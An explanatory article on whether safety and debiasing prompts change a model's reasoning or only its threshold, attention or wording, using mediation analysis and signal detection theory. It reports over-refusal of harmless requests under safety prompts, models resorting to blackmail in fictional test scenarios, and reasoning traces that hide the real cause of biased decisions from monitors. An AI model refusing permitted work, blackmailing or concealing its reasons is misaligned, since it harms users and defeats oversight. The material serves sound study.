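# Do Safety Prompts Change a Model's Reasoning or Only What It Attends To?

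## Safety prompts and the rival explanations of their effect

A safety prompt is text added to a language model's input to make its behaviour safer or fairer. It doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. Developers use some safety prompts to make chatbots refuse requests that could cause harm. Others, called debiasing prompts, are meant to stop irrelevant cues, such as an applicant's race or a stray number, from affecting the answer. Safety prompts take almost no effort to add and often change a model's output, but why they do so is much less clear.

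The running example is a bank that uses a model to recommend for or against consumer loans. One applicant wants to borrow 10,000 US dollars over 36 months. The applicant earns 50,000 a year in a job held for three years, pays 500 a month on existing debts, has a credit score of 680 and 5,000 in savings, and has not missed a payment in five years. The file also lists the applicant as a citizen of a non-Western country. The model recommends rejection. When the bank adds an instruction to disregard nationality and runs the same file again, the model recommends approval.

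The finances come from *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026). In that study, 18 models rated this application from 0 to 100 while Chupilkin varied the applicant's gender, race, age, citizenship and education. The reversal is invented, and it is more extreme than the average effects Chupilkin found. Non-Western citizenship lowered the mean credit rating by 0.61 points, with a confidence interval (−1.27 to 0.06) that just includes zero. The direction of the effect differed between models.

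### How a prompt enters the computation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, appends it and repeats the process. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator of a service places before the user's material. The model processes both as tokens in a single sequence, so the sentence about nationality and the line with the credit score go through the same computation.

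That machinery is a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds a list of numbers for every token, the token's internal state, and the next layer revises it. Attention adds information from earlier tokens to a token's internal state, and the attention weights set how much comes from each. Information flows only forward, so the last token before the answer can draw on everything in an applicant's file, including the name, income and credit score. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a study of mortgage decisions, examined the internal state at that token for this reason.

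In the loan case, an instruction placed before the file can change how the model processes every line of it, while one placed after the file can change only what the model later takes from lines it has already processed.

Many models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the final answer. The trace consists of ordinary tokens, which the model uses like any others. Deliberation here means the computation that weighs the facts of a case to reach a decision, whether or not the model writes it out. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, give a good reason to distinguish it from the trace. In four open reasoning models, they trained a simple classifier on the internal state at the first token of the trace. It predicted whether the model would refuse a request with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88%, where guessing gives 50%. Much of the decision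 seems to have been in place before the visible reasoning began, but probably not all of it, because *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that fixing one particular trace substantially narrows the variation in whether a model refuses.

### Four explanations of the changed recommendation

A safety prompt might change how the model deliberates, which is the explanation a bank would hope for. On this explanation, nationality used to count against the applicant, either openly or by affecting how the model judged other facts, and under the prompt it no longer does. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the kind of bias a prompt may need to correct. In one of its loan applications, adding a single sentence on religious affiliation changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, although the finances were identical. In one trace, the model treated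 the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while in the other it treated the same ratio as minor compared with the applicant's creditworthiness. Neither trace cited religion. If a prompt changed the model's deliberation, the ratio would count equally in both versions.

If a safety prompt changes only what the model attends to, the model takes less information from the line that lists nationality, and perhaps more from the lines around it, but weighs that information as before. However, information about nationality is rarely confined to one line. In *MortarBench* (2026), a test of models that process mortgage applications, seven models had to identify deposits that might be of foreign origin. They picked out transfers from English names in only 15.7% of cases and transfers from non-English names far more often. A model that skips the nationality line can still infer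 a foreign origin from a surname.

The model may also have become readier to approve, whatever the file contains. This is a threshold shift, meaning that the model gives one answer more readily but is no better or worse at telling cases apart. It can look exactly like fairness. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) added fairness instructions to fictional job applications and gave them to Gemma 2B Instruct, a small open model. Under several of the instructions, the gap between racial groups fell to zero because the model rejected everybody. On university admissions, LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct accepted everybody under some prompts. Larger models may fail less crudely, but any model whose decisions no longer depend on the file will also show no gap between groups.

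Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, checked for this danger. Their two best debiasing prompts sharply reduced discrimination in Claude 2.0's decisions, which still had a correlation of about 92% with the original ones. This is good evidence against a collapse into one uniform answer, but weaker evidence against a threshold shift, because raising every score by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged.

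Anchoring, the pull of an answer toward a salient cue whether or not it is relevant, can produce much the same result through a different mechanism. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) studies the standard form, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt shifts a numerical judgement. In the loan case, the cue would be the debiasing prompt. A sentence about unfair treatment would make approval the conspicuous answer, and the recommendation would drift toward it.

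Finally, a safety prompt may change only the wording of the model's answer. For example, the model may write "approve, subject to further checks" instead of "reject", but a loan officer would handle the file the same way after reading either. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, found a similar pattern with persona prompts, which tell a model to act as someone with a trait such as agreeableness or honesty. The personas changed how positively the models wrote about demographic groups but mostly left the gaps between groups unchanged. Only a small minority of the 144 combinations of persona and subject area showed a reliable change in those gaps. The personas were short descriptions of character with no instruction about bias, so an explicit debiasing prompt might have a larger effect.

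### What each explanation predicts

All four explanations fit the original file, so the bank needs other files and prompts to tell them apart. It could test two new applicants. One has the same citizenship but a credit score of 520 and recent defaults, and ought to be turned down. The other has sound finances and a file that omits citizenship but contains a foreign name. The bank could also reword the instruction, for example by asking for an assessment "as though the citizenship line were blank", and run a borderline file with no sign of nationality, where the instruction should make no difference.

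| Explanation | Weak finances, citizenship listed | Sound finances, foreign name only | Reworded instruction | No sign of nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed deliberation | Still rejected | Approved | Same effect | No change |
| Changed attention | Still rejected, unless the model also skips a relevant line | The name still counts against the applicant | Effect depends on whether the words pick out the right line | Little or no change |
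| Threshold shift or anchoring | Approval more likely | Approval more likely | Effect follows how strongly the words favour approval | Approval more likely |
| Different wording only | Same assessment in softer language | Same assessment in softer language | Phrasing follows the prompt | Phrasing may change, assessment does not |

The file without any sign of nationality is the most useful of these tests and the easiest to forget. If approvals rise there too, the prompt has some effect other than removing nationality from the decision. The weak applicant provides a similar check. For refusals, the nearest equivalent is to count how often the model refuses both harmless and harmful requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, conclude from such counts that system prompts mainly change a model's willingness to refuse.

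*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a prompt that stresses contradiction helps models catch more real contradictions between pairs of sentences. Counting only the contradictions caught would be misleading, because a model that answers "contradiction" more often, whatever the sentences, will also catch more of them. The paper therefore also tracks how often the model gives that answer overall.

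Rewording the instruction is the weakest test on its own. Models react to small changes of wording for many reasons, so an effect that depends on the exact wording does not favor any one explanation. Changes in deliberation are also hard to distinguish from changes in attention by looking at outputs. The foreign name only partly distinguishes them, because a prompt might also steer a model away from names.

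### Why the answer matters in practice

A bank tests its prompt on some loan files and then uses it on others. If the prompt has changed how the model weighs the facts, the bank has some reason to expect the benefit to carry over. If the prompt has instead shifted the threshold for approval, the benefit depends on the mix of applicants, and a run of weak applications will lead to bad loans.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen job applicants under four different anti-bias instructions. In simple tests, racial bias in four open models stayed below 2%. The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture without changing the instructions. Differences in interview rates between groups reached 12% in some of these richer settings. Low bias in the simple tests therefore did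 not guarantee low bias in the richer ones, though the results do not establish which explanation of the instructions' effect held in the simple tests.

Equal outcomes can also hide information that the model still holds. Tripathy and Buckmann compared matched mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a White applicant, and found no difference in the decisions. The model's internal states did differ, and the difference grew in later layers. Adding that difference back into the middle layers could reverse nearly all decisions in one direction, but had much less effect in the other. They also found that an attacker could tune the prompt until the model discriminated. The main comparison used no debiasing prompt, so the result is not direct evidence about such prompts. But it does show that equal decisions in one test are weak evidence that decisions will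 be equal with another prompt or another kind of file.

The other practical question is whether someone reading the trace would notice a failure. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that monitoring the trace is informative only if the trace shapes the answer. In the hiring experiments, Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and none of the traces acknowledged either. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in 12.4% of the loan responses where religion had changed the outcome.

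Suppose the bank's prompt stops working on some new type of file. If the model decides by way of its written reasoning, the trace should show it using nationality again, or at least treating the debts in a suspicious way. If it does not, the trace may give a plausible financial argument for a decision that was based on nationality. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) finds that reliance on the written reasoning varies considerably between models and tasks, and that it cannot be determined from behaviour alone. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports that traces which never mention a hint can still carry part of its influence to the answer, so a trace that omits nationality does not prove that nationality was irrelevant.

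### Making the question precise

The four explanations can all be true at once. A debiasing prompt could weaken the influence of the citizenship line, make approval somewhat more likely in all cases and soften the language. The categories also overlap easily, as an experiment in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) shows. Longer reasoning did not reduce anchoring on irrelevant numbers, but a one-line instruction to restate every number before answering seemed to reduce it slightly (the test had only five items, and the result fell just short of statistical significance). That instruction is arguably an intervention on both attention and reasoning, because it puts the numbers into the model's own text, where later tokens can draw on them again.

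Attention in a language model is part of how it reasons, whereas in everyday speech attending to something means noticing it before reasoning about it. To weigh income against debt, for example, the model has to bring the two figures together, and it does this through attention, layer after layer. A change in attention may therefore be how the model's deliberation changes. Attention weights alone are also not enough to settle the question. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which attention and similar signals of importance did not always reflect what had driven a model's decision.

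An experiment therefore can't answer "reasoning or attention?" until the question is made more specific. To do that, an experimenter can choose one thing that might carry the prompt's effect, such as the reasoning trace, the internal state at the last token, or the information that flows from the citizenship line. The experimenter can then measure how much of the change in the recommendation passes through it (a routed effect) and how much remains when it is held as it was without the prompt (a direct effect).

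## Direct effects and effects routed through written reasoning

The reasoning trace is the easiest mediator to study because an experimenter can read, save and replace it. Suppose the bank's model writes three paragraphs about the applicant's income and debts before it recommends approval. The instruction to disregard nationality may have changed the recommendation by changing those paragraphs, or in some way that does not depend on them. Statisticians try to separate these two effects with causal mediation analysis. Much of this method comes from epidemiology, where the cause is usually an exposure such as a drug and the outcome is an illness.

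Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, examined when researchers can separate an exposure's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave general definitions of both that do not assume that causes simply add up. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works. A trial that compares treated with untreated patients measures the drug's total effect, including any effect of the aspirin.

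Pearl isolates the drug's direct effect by imagining a patient who gets the drug but takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken untreated. He isolates the effect through aspirin by imagining a patient who doesn't get the drug but takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken if treated. In the loan case, the safety prompt corresponds to the drug and the trace to the aspirin.

### Four runs on one loan file

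Let x be the plain input, meaning the loan file and the question, and let s be the same input with the safety prompt added. The model writes trace c after x and trace c_s after s. Then p(x,c) is the probability that the model recommends approval when it has x and c in front of it, and the other combinations work the same way. The effects are differences between these probabilities:

- Total effect = p(s,c_s) − p(x,c)
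- Direct effect = p(s,c) − p(x,c)
- Routed effect = p(x,c_s) − p(x,c)

Two of the four combinations occur in ordinary use. The experimenter has to construct the other two by pasting a trace from one run after the input from the other. Here are some invented results for the applicant with the non-Western citizenship:

| | Trace written without the prompt (c) | Trace written with the prompt (c_s) |
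|---|---|---|
| Plain input (x) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Input with safety prompt (s) | 0.35 | 0.80 |

The total effect is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Adding the prompt but keeping the old trace raises the probability of approval to 0.35, so the direct effect is 0.15. Keeping the plain input but pasting in the new trace raises it to 0.50, so the routed effect is 0.30. Together these make 0.45, which leaves 0.15 of the total unexplained. That remainder is the interaction, the extra change that appears only when the prompt and the new trace are both present:

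- Interaction = p(s,c_s) − p(s,c) − p(x,c_s) + p(x,c)

An interaction could arise here if, for example, the new trace includes a remark that citizenship has to be set aside as instructed. That remark would probably affect the answer less if the instruction were missing from the input, because it would refer to something that isn't there.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses the same formulas for direct and routed effects to study hints, which are text added to a question that points to one of the answers. It measures effects on the probability of the hinted answer, but also tracks the combined probability of all the others. A bank whose model can approve, reject or refer a case to a human would likewise need to track more than one probability, because a prompt could make rejection less likely without making approval much more likely.

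### Why the share that passes through the trace is ambiguous

The percentage of the prompt's effect that the trace mediates depends on whether the safety prompt is in place when the trace is swapped. Without the safety prompt, the routed effect is 0.30 out of a total of 0.60, or half. But an analyst could just as reasonably keep the safety prompt and swap the new trace for the old one. The probability of approval then rises by 0.45, from 0.35 to 0.80, and the trace appears to mediate three quarters of the effect. The difference between 0.30 and 0.45 is the interaction. The direct effect also varies, from 0.15 with the old trace to 0.30 with the new one.

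*A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* (VanderWeele, 2013) reports the interaction separately instead of including it in the indirect effect. For the loan file, 25% of the total effect is direct, 50% is routed through the written reasoning and 25% comes from the interaction.

Pearl proved that the total effect of adding a cause equals its routed effect minus the direct effect of removing that cause, which explains the mismatch. Removing the safety prompt while keeping the new trace lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.50, a direct effect of −0.30, so the total effect is 0.30 − (−0.30) = 0.60. In a linear system, removing the prompt would exactly undo the direct effect of adding it, so the direct and routed effects would sum to the total. We shouldn't expect a language model to be linear in this sense.

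In an extreme case, the whole effect comes from the interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks the disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the treatment works. A trace that concludes "the rule given above settles this case" might work the same way if the model acted on it only when the input contained a rule.

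Percentages also stop making sense as shares of the total when the direct and routed effects have opposite signs. In Pearl's example, a contraceptive pill is suspected of causing blood clots directly, but it also reduces them indirectly by preventing pregnancy, which encourages clots. If a safety prompt had a direct effect of 0.25, a routed effect of −0.20 and no interaction, the total would be 0.05 and the direct share would be 500%.

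Finally, probabilities cannot exceed 1. Suppose approval starts at 0.60, and the prompt alone and the new trace alone would each raise it to 0.90. Their separate effects sum to 0.60, but together they can add at most 0.40, so the interaction must be −0.20 or lower, even if the prompt and the trace act independently. Reporting all four probabilities is therefore better than reporting any share calculated from them.

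### Which trace to hold fixed

The direct effect defined above holds the trace fixed at what the model wrote without the safety prompt. Pearl calls this a natural direct effect. An experimenter could instead impose the same trace in every run, which gives a controlled direct effect. The simplest choice is an empty trace, which makes the model answer immediately with and without the safety prompt.

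The natural direct effect can be zero when the controlled direct effect is not. Pearl describes a drug that helps a patient only when taken with aspirin, and the patient takes aspirin only when given the drug. The natural direct effect is zero because it holds aspirin at its untreated level, which is none. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the experimenter gives aspirin in both conditions.

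Whether to measure controlled or natural effects depends on the decision. Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, argue that controlled effects may be more useful for public health questions, because a health authority can set a mediator to a chosen level. A bank considering turning off written reasoning to save money faces a similar question. A bank that wants to know how its prompt works needs natural effects, partly because the routed effect has no controlled version. Holding the trace constant blocks the routed effect and leaves the direct one, but there is nothing to hold constant that would block the direct effect and leave only the routed one.

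### What is easier than in studies of people

In research on people, the mixed conditions are the main obstacle. Researchers cannot observe a treated patient taking the amount of aspirin they would have taken untreated, because learning that amount requires leaving the patient untreated. Robins and Greenland showed that randomising the treatment does not solve this problem, even in a crossover trial, where each participant receives both treatment and control in turn. If the treatment and the intermediate variable interact, randomising both is still not enough.

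Epidemiologists therefore rely on assumptions, and Naimi and colleagues list four. The first three are that there is no uncontrolled common cause of the exposure and the outcome, of the mediator and the outcome, or of the exposure and the mediator. The fourth is that the exposure does not affect anything that influences both the mediator and the outcome. Data can never confirm the independence that the fourth assumption is meant to secure, because that independence relates what would happen to someone under treatment to what would happen to the same person without it.

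Naimi and colleagues use hormone replacement therapy to illustrate the practical difficulty. Women on the therapy see doctors more often and have more mammograms, which detect more cancers. To isolate the therapy's effect through screening, researchers would have to give women who are not on it exactly the screening they would have had if they were, which no health authority could do.

With a language model, the experimenter can do the equivalent by copying text. They run the loan file with the safety prompt, save the trace, place it after the plain input and measure the probability of approval. The weights are the same in every run and nothing carries over between runs, so the experimenter can test the same "patient" as often as necessary.

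The experimenter also sets both the input and the trace, which rules out the three kinds of uncontrolled common cause. The remaining assumption would fail if someone only observed the model in use, because the safety prompt changes the internal states at the file's tokens, and these states affect both the trace and the answer. The experimenter doesn't need this assumption, because they can run the mixed condition instead of inferring its result.

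Pasting in a reasoning trace works best with open models. For closed models that did not accept inserted reasoning, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, had to put an imitation reasoning section in the visible response. The experimenter also has to decide where to cut the trace. In many traces the verdict appears before the end, so pasting in the whole trace also pastes in the answer.

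### What stays hard

The model's responses in the mixed conditions may be weak evidence of how it normally reaches a decision, because it would rarely encounter these combinations in normal use. In one condition, the input tells the model to ignore nationality, but the trace counts nationality against the applicant. In the other, the trace may refer to an instruction that is not in the input.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) placed models in fictional scenarios where the models sometimes resorted to blackmail or whistleblowing. They then inserted sentences into the reasoning traces that might discourage this behaviour, such as expressions of doubt. The sentences had little effect on the final behaviour when they were written by the researchers, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's traces in other contexts. The researchers also had the model generate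 many possible continuations at the same point and picked ones with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and in some cases they eliminated the behaviour entirely.

The pasted trace in the loan experiment also comes from the same model in another context, so the experiment could understate the effect of traces. But a complete trace is at least coherent, unlike an argument with a single foreign sentence inserted in the middle.

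Wang and colleagues tested whether models notice inserted text. They used low-stakes choices on which a model had a stable preference, such as indie or blockbuster games, and inserted the beginning of a reasoning trace that argued for the other option. Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned the inserted position in 48.6% of cases. When the researchers asked it whether any of the text had been inserted, its balanced accuracy was 67.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Across models, the two measures were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08), so a model may return to its usual answer without recognising the tampering. All the models were far more likely to abandon the inserted position when it went against their preference.

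Both mixed conditions in the loan experiment contain this kind of conflict. With the plain input, the model leans toward rejection while the pasted trace supports approval. If the model drifts back toward rejection, p(x,c_s) comes out too low. With the safety prompt and the old trace, the drift goes the other way and p(s,c) comes out too high. The experiment would then understate the routed effect and overstate the direct one. Wang and colleagues cut the traces off mid-sentence and let the model continue, which gave it a chance to change course. Asking for the answer immediately after a finished trace makes this less likely but probably doesn't eliminate it.

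Another difficulty is that a model samples its trace, so c and c_s can each vary across runs on the same input. Each probability in the table should therefore be an average over many traces. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), which tests whether text inserted into a trace changes the answer, drew 100 responses per model for each of its 50 queries in every condition.

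Even a precise average of 0.50 for p(x,c_s) could mean either that every pasted trace gives a 0.50 probability of approval, or that half of the traces make approval certain and the other half make it impossible. In the second case, we would want to know what distinguishes the two groups of traces, which the average doesn't show.

The new trace may also differ from the old one in ways unrelated to its content. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that when written reasoning improves performance, the cause could be the visible text, the additional computation or the internal states that the text helps to organise. If a safety prompt doubles the length of the trace, the routed effect includes any effect of the extra length. The paper suggests a comparison with additional text of matched length that lacks the relevant content. If that text raises approvals as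 much as c_s does, the argument in c_s did not cause the increase.

### What a text mediator leaves out

When the experimenter pastes c after s, only the words of c stay the same. The model processes them again with the safety prompt in its context, so its internal states at those words can differ from those in the original run. A sentence such as "the debts are manageable" might therefore contribute more to an approval than before. In this analysis, such a change counts as part of the direct effect, although in everyday language we would say the prompt changed how the model used its reasoning.

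An experimenter who objects to this can choose another mediator. *Bypassing the Rationale* uses the model's internal states at the trace tokens. It replaces them through activation patching, which copies internal states from one run into another, and measures how much performance falls compared with matched control patches. This is a different quantity from the routed effect defined above, and the two need not agree, since a model might depend heavily on those states even if the exact words of the trace hardly matter.

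Smaller mediators can still interact. Attention heads, for example, are the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that intervening on two heads together in GPT2-small, an early and very small language model, could have an effect quite different from the sum of the heads' separate effects.

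An effect also has more possible definitions when there are more mediators. According to *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, with two mediators, the effect that passes through only one of them has eight versions, depending on how the experimenter sets everything else. So published percentages for "the effect through attention" or "the effect through the trace" are hard to compare unless researchers state which version they measured.

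### Varying the cue and the prompt together

To evaluate a debiasing prompt, the bank needs to know how the prompt changes the effect of the cue, so it has to vary both the cue and the prompt. Measuring the effect of the prompt alone is not enough, because a threshold shift could also raise one applicant's chance of approval by 0.60.

It needs two versions of the file that are identical except that one lists a Western citizenship and the other a non-Western one. The model processes each version with and without the safety prompt, which produces four traces. The bank then combines both versions of the file with both traces, separately for each prompt condition. The outcome in this invented example is the probability of rejection:

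| Citizenship in the file | Trace written for | Without safety prompt | With safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | Western applicant | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Non-Western | Western applicant | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Western | Non-Western applicant | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Non-Western | Non-Western applicant | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Without the safety prompt, non-Western citizenship raises the probability of rejection by 0.10 directly and by 0.20 through the reasoning trace. With the prompt, the direct effect is 0.08 and the routed effect is 0.02. The file and the trace don't interact in either condition, so the two effects add up, and the total falls from 0.30 to 0.10. The routed effect accounts for 0.18 of that 0.20 reduction, and four fifths of the remaining bias is direct. An auditor who judged the prompt by the traces alone would think it had nearly solved the problem, but a non-Western applicant would still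 be ten percentage points more likely to be rejected.

In the first row, the safety prompt lowers the Western applicant's probability of rejection from 0.30 to 0.25, although there was presumably no bias against this applicant to correct. Some of the improvement for the non-Western applicant may therefore come from a general shift toward approval. Such a shift can also shrink the gap between two groups by moving both probabilities closer to zero. One way to check for this is to compare log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of rejection divided by the probability of approval, which have no floor or ceiling. On that scale the gap falls from 1.25 to 0.48, so in this example the shift toward approval does not account for the whole reduction.

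The word "direct" has another meaning in discrimination cases. Pearl cites an American court ruling on employment in which the test is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. The direct effect of race is then whatever does not pass through qualifications. The two loan files contain identical finances, so the entire effect of citizenship is direct in the court's sense, including the part that passes through the trace. A bank therefore can't defend a biased decision by showing that the bias passed through written reasoning.

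The design also has a practical weakness. If a trace mentions the applicant's citizenship, it contradicts the file the experimenter pairs it with. Deleting the mention fixes this, but the edited trace is no longer text the model wrote, which carries the risks described above. The problem may be smaller than it seems, because traces often omit the cue that influenced them.

Macar and colleagues studied how a cue can act through a model's written reasoning. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether to interview candidates for an IT job, and showed it each résumé under names that suggested a Black or a White man or woman. They generated 500 reasoning traces for each combination of résumé and name, grouped similar sentences, and estimated how the chance of an interview changed after each kind of sentence. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified lowered that chance considerably.

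A type of sentence in the model's reasoning contributes to bias when it changes the decision and appears more often for one group than for another. A debiasing prompt could make the model call candidates overqualified equally often, whatever their names, or it could leave those remarks unchanged and reduce their influence on the decision. The cue's effect through the written reasoning would fall in both cases, so a researcher would have to examine the sentences to tell which had happened.

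### Why the route does not settle whether the model deliberated

A careful experiment might find that most of a prompt's effect passes through the trace even if the model did not deliberate. The trace might contain only the statement that nationality must not count and that approval is therefore the fair outcome, with nothing about the applicant's debts. Pasting this trace after the plain input might well raise the probability of approval, and the experiment would show a large routed effect, although the trace had only passed on the prompt's instruction.

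Even when a trace influences the decision, the reasons it states may have little effect. In the blackmail scenarios, some traces included statements about the model's own survival. Macar and colleagues repeatedly regenerated the text until this idea was gone from the whole trace, and the model's final behaviour hardly changed. Sentences that planned an action had more influence. In the loan case, a passing remark about the debts could likewise decide the outcome while a statement that the assessment will be fair has little effect.

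The direct effect includes everything the prompt does other than by changing the words of the trace. This can include a good deal of weighing, so reading a direct effect as a mere change in attention is the opposite mistake. One sign of this weighing is that Ri and colleagues could predict refusals at the start of the trace. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports that the same internal features had similar effects on the answer whether the model reasoned in writing or answered directly, which suggests that a model can use much the same information either way.

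The route and the kind of processing are therefore separate questions, and a safety prompt's effect could fall into any of four cells:

| | The prompt changes how the model weighs the case | The prompt does not change how the model weighs the case |
|---|---|---|
| **Routed through the trace** | The trace compares debts with income and no longer treats the same debts as worse for a foreign applicant. The answer follows from that comparison. | The trace repeats the instruction and concludes that approval is fair. The answer follows the trace. |
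| **Direct** | The model makes the new comparison in its internal states, and the wording of the trace has little influence. | The prompt makes "approve" more likely whatever the file contains, or the model takes less information from the citizenship line. |

The four runs on the original loan file show which row applies. To learn about the column, the bank has to change the facts of the case, for example by repeating the runs for the applicant with weak finances. If traces written under the safety prompt also raise this applicant's chance of approval by 0.30, they probably contain a preference for approval that has little to do with the finances. That explanation becomes much less likely if the traces help only the applicant with sound finances. The experimenter still has to intervene inside the model to tell whether the prompt changed how the model weighs information or made it skip the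 citizenship line.

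## Whether safety prompts improve discrimination or lower the threshold for refusing

A safety prompt that helps a model recognise harm should make it refuse more harmful requests but not more harmless ones, while a prompt that lowers its threshold for refusing should make it refuse more of both. In practice, refusals of both often rise. Signal detection theory can be used to calculate whether refusals of harmful requests rise by more than a lower threshold alone would produce.

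### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

In this theory, a refused harmful request is a hit and a refused harmless request is a false alarm. Each request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm, and the model refuses when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests give more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap, so the model makes some errors wherever the threshold lies. The simplest version assumes that the evidence is normally distributed in both groups, with the same spread.

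Let H be the hit rate and FA the false alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then:

- Discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)
- Threshold: c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The first quantity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups. It is zero if the model refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often. The second, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups. The model leans toward answering when c is positive and toward refusing when c is negative.

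Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. The z-values are 0.842 and −1.282, so discrimination (d′) is 2.12 and the threshold for refusing (c) is 0.22. With a safety prompt, the model refuses 92% of harmful requests and about 24% of harmless ones. The z-values are now 1.405 and −0.718, so d′ is still 2.12 but c has fallen to −0.34, and the lower threshold explains the whole increase in refusals.

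| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Prompt that lowers the threshold | 92% | 24% | 2.12 | −0.34 |
| Prompt that improves discrimination | 92% | 10% | 2.69 | −0.06 |

The two prompts would look the same in an evaluation that used only harmful requests, but the difference would be obvious to users. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, the prompt that lowers the threshold makes the model refuse 12 more of them and about 1,350 more harmless ones.

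In the last row, c also falls, although the model refuses harmless requests no more often than before. This happens because c is measured from the midpoint between the groups, which moves when the groups move apart. A lower c therefore suggests a pure threshold shift only if d′ stays the same.

A real prompt produced almost exactly the pattern in the second row. *PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) presents a long system prompt that tells a model to refuse dangerous requests supportively and point the user to sources of help. The paper tests it on *XSTest* (2023), which contains 250 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe requests. Compared with a generic prompt, the *PsychoSafe* prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's refusals of unsafe requests from 63.0% to 78.5%, and of harmless ones from 12.4% to 24.0%. These rates give a d′ of 1.49 with the generic prompt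 and 1.50 with the *PsychoSafe* prompt, while c falls from 0.41 to −0.04.

The prompt also told the model to judge the user's intent from context and to treat educational questions as harmless. These instructions apparently did not help it distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, although 450 requests may be too few to detect a modest change in d′.

### Thirteen models and 72 prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth ran the same kind of test on 13 models with 72 system prompts. The prompts belong to eight families, each with its own priority:

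- answering directly
- refusing harmful requests
- asking about unclear requests
- relying on sufficient evidence
- following higher-ranking instructions
- treating quoted text as data
- giving safe partial help
- analysing harmful text without obeying it

Each family has three levels of clarity. A vague prompt contains only the priority ("Be safety-first when responding"), an explicit one specifies when it applies, and the most detailed adds instructions for uncertain cases.

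The ten open models received 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests. Three commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received far fewer. A separate language model labelled each response without seeing the request or the system prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated d′ and c for every combination of model, family and clarity.

They report the size of each effect as a partial eta squared, which is the variation a factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation.

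| Factor | Effect on threshold (c) | Effect on discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.942 | 0.914 |
| Prompt family | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| Prompt clarity | 0.188 | 0.014 (not significant) |

How well a model separates harmful from harmless requests thus depends mostly on the model, while the prompt mainly affects how readily it refuses. All 13 models refused more readily under the Refuse prompts than under the Answer prompts, with an average c of 0.302 compared with 0.553. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, that difference would raise the share of harmful requests refused from 74% to 82% and the share of harmless ones refused from 4% to 7%.

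Clearer prompts also lowered the models' threshold for refusing. The average c fell from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.435 for explicit ones and 0.363 for the most detailed. Discrimination hardly changed (d′ was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41), even though the detailed prompts spell out which requests the model should answer. One of the Refuse prompts even includes a warning against refusing harmless analysis that only mentions unsafe content.

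Prompt family had some effect on discrimination. Average d′ was 2.46 under the Answer prompts, 2.28 under Clarify and 2.25 under Evidence. Eta squared is based on squared differences, so it exaggerates how much more the prompts affected the threshold than discrimination. The gap in c between the Refuse and Answer prompts shifts z(H) and z(FA) by 0.25 each, while the gap in d′ between the Answer and Evidence prompts shifts each by about 0.10. Most other differences in d′ between families were not significant, and their direction varied between models.

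### What the scoring can hide

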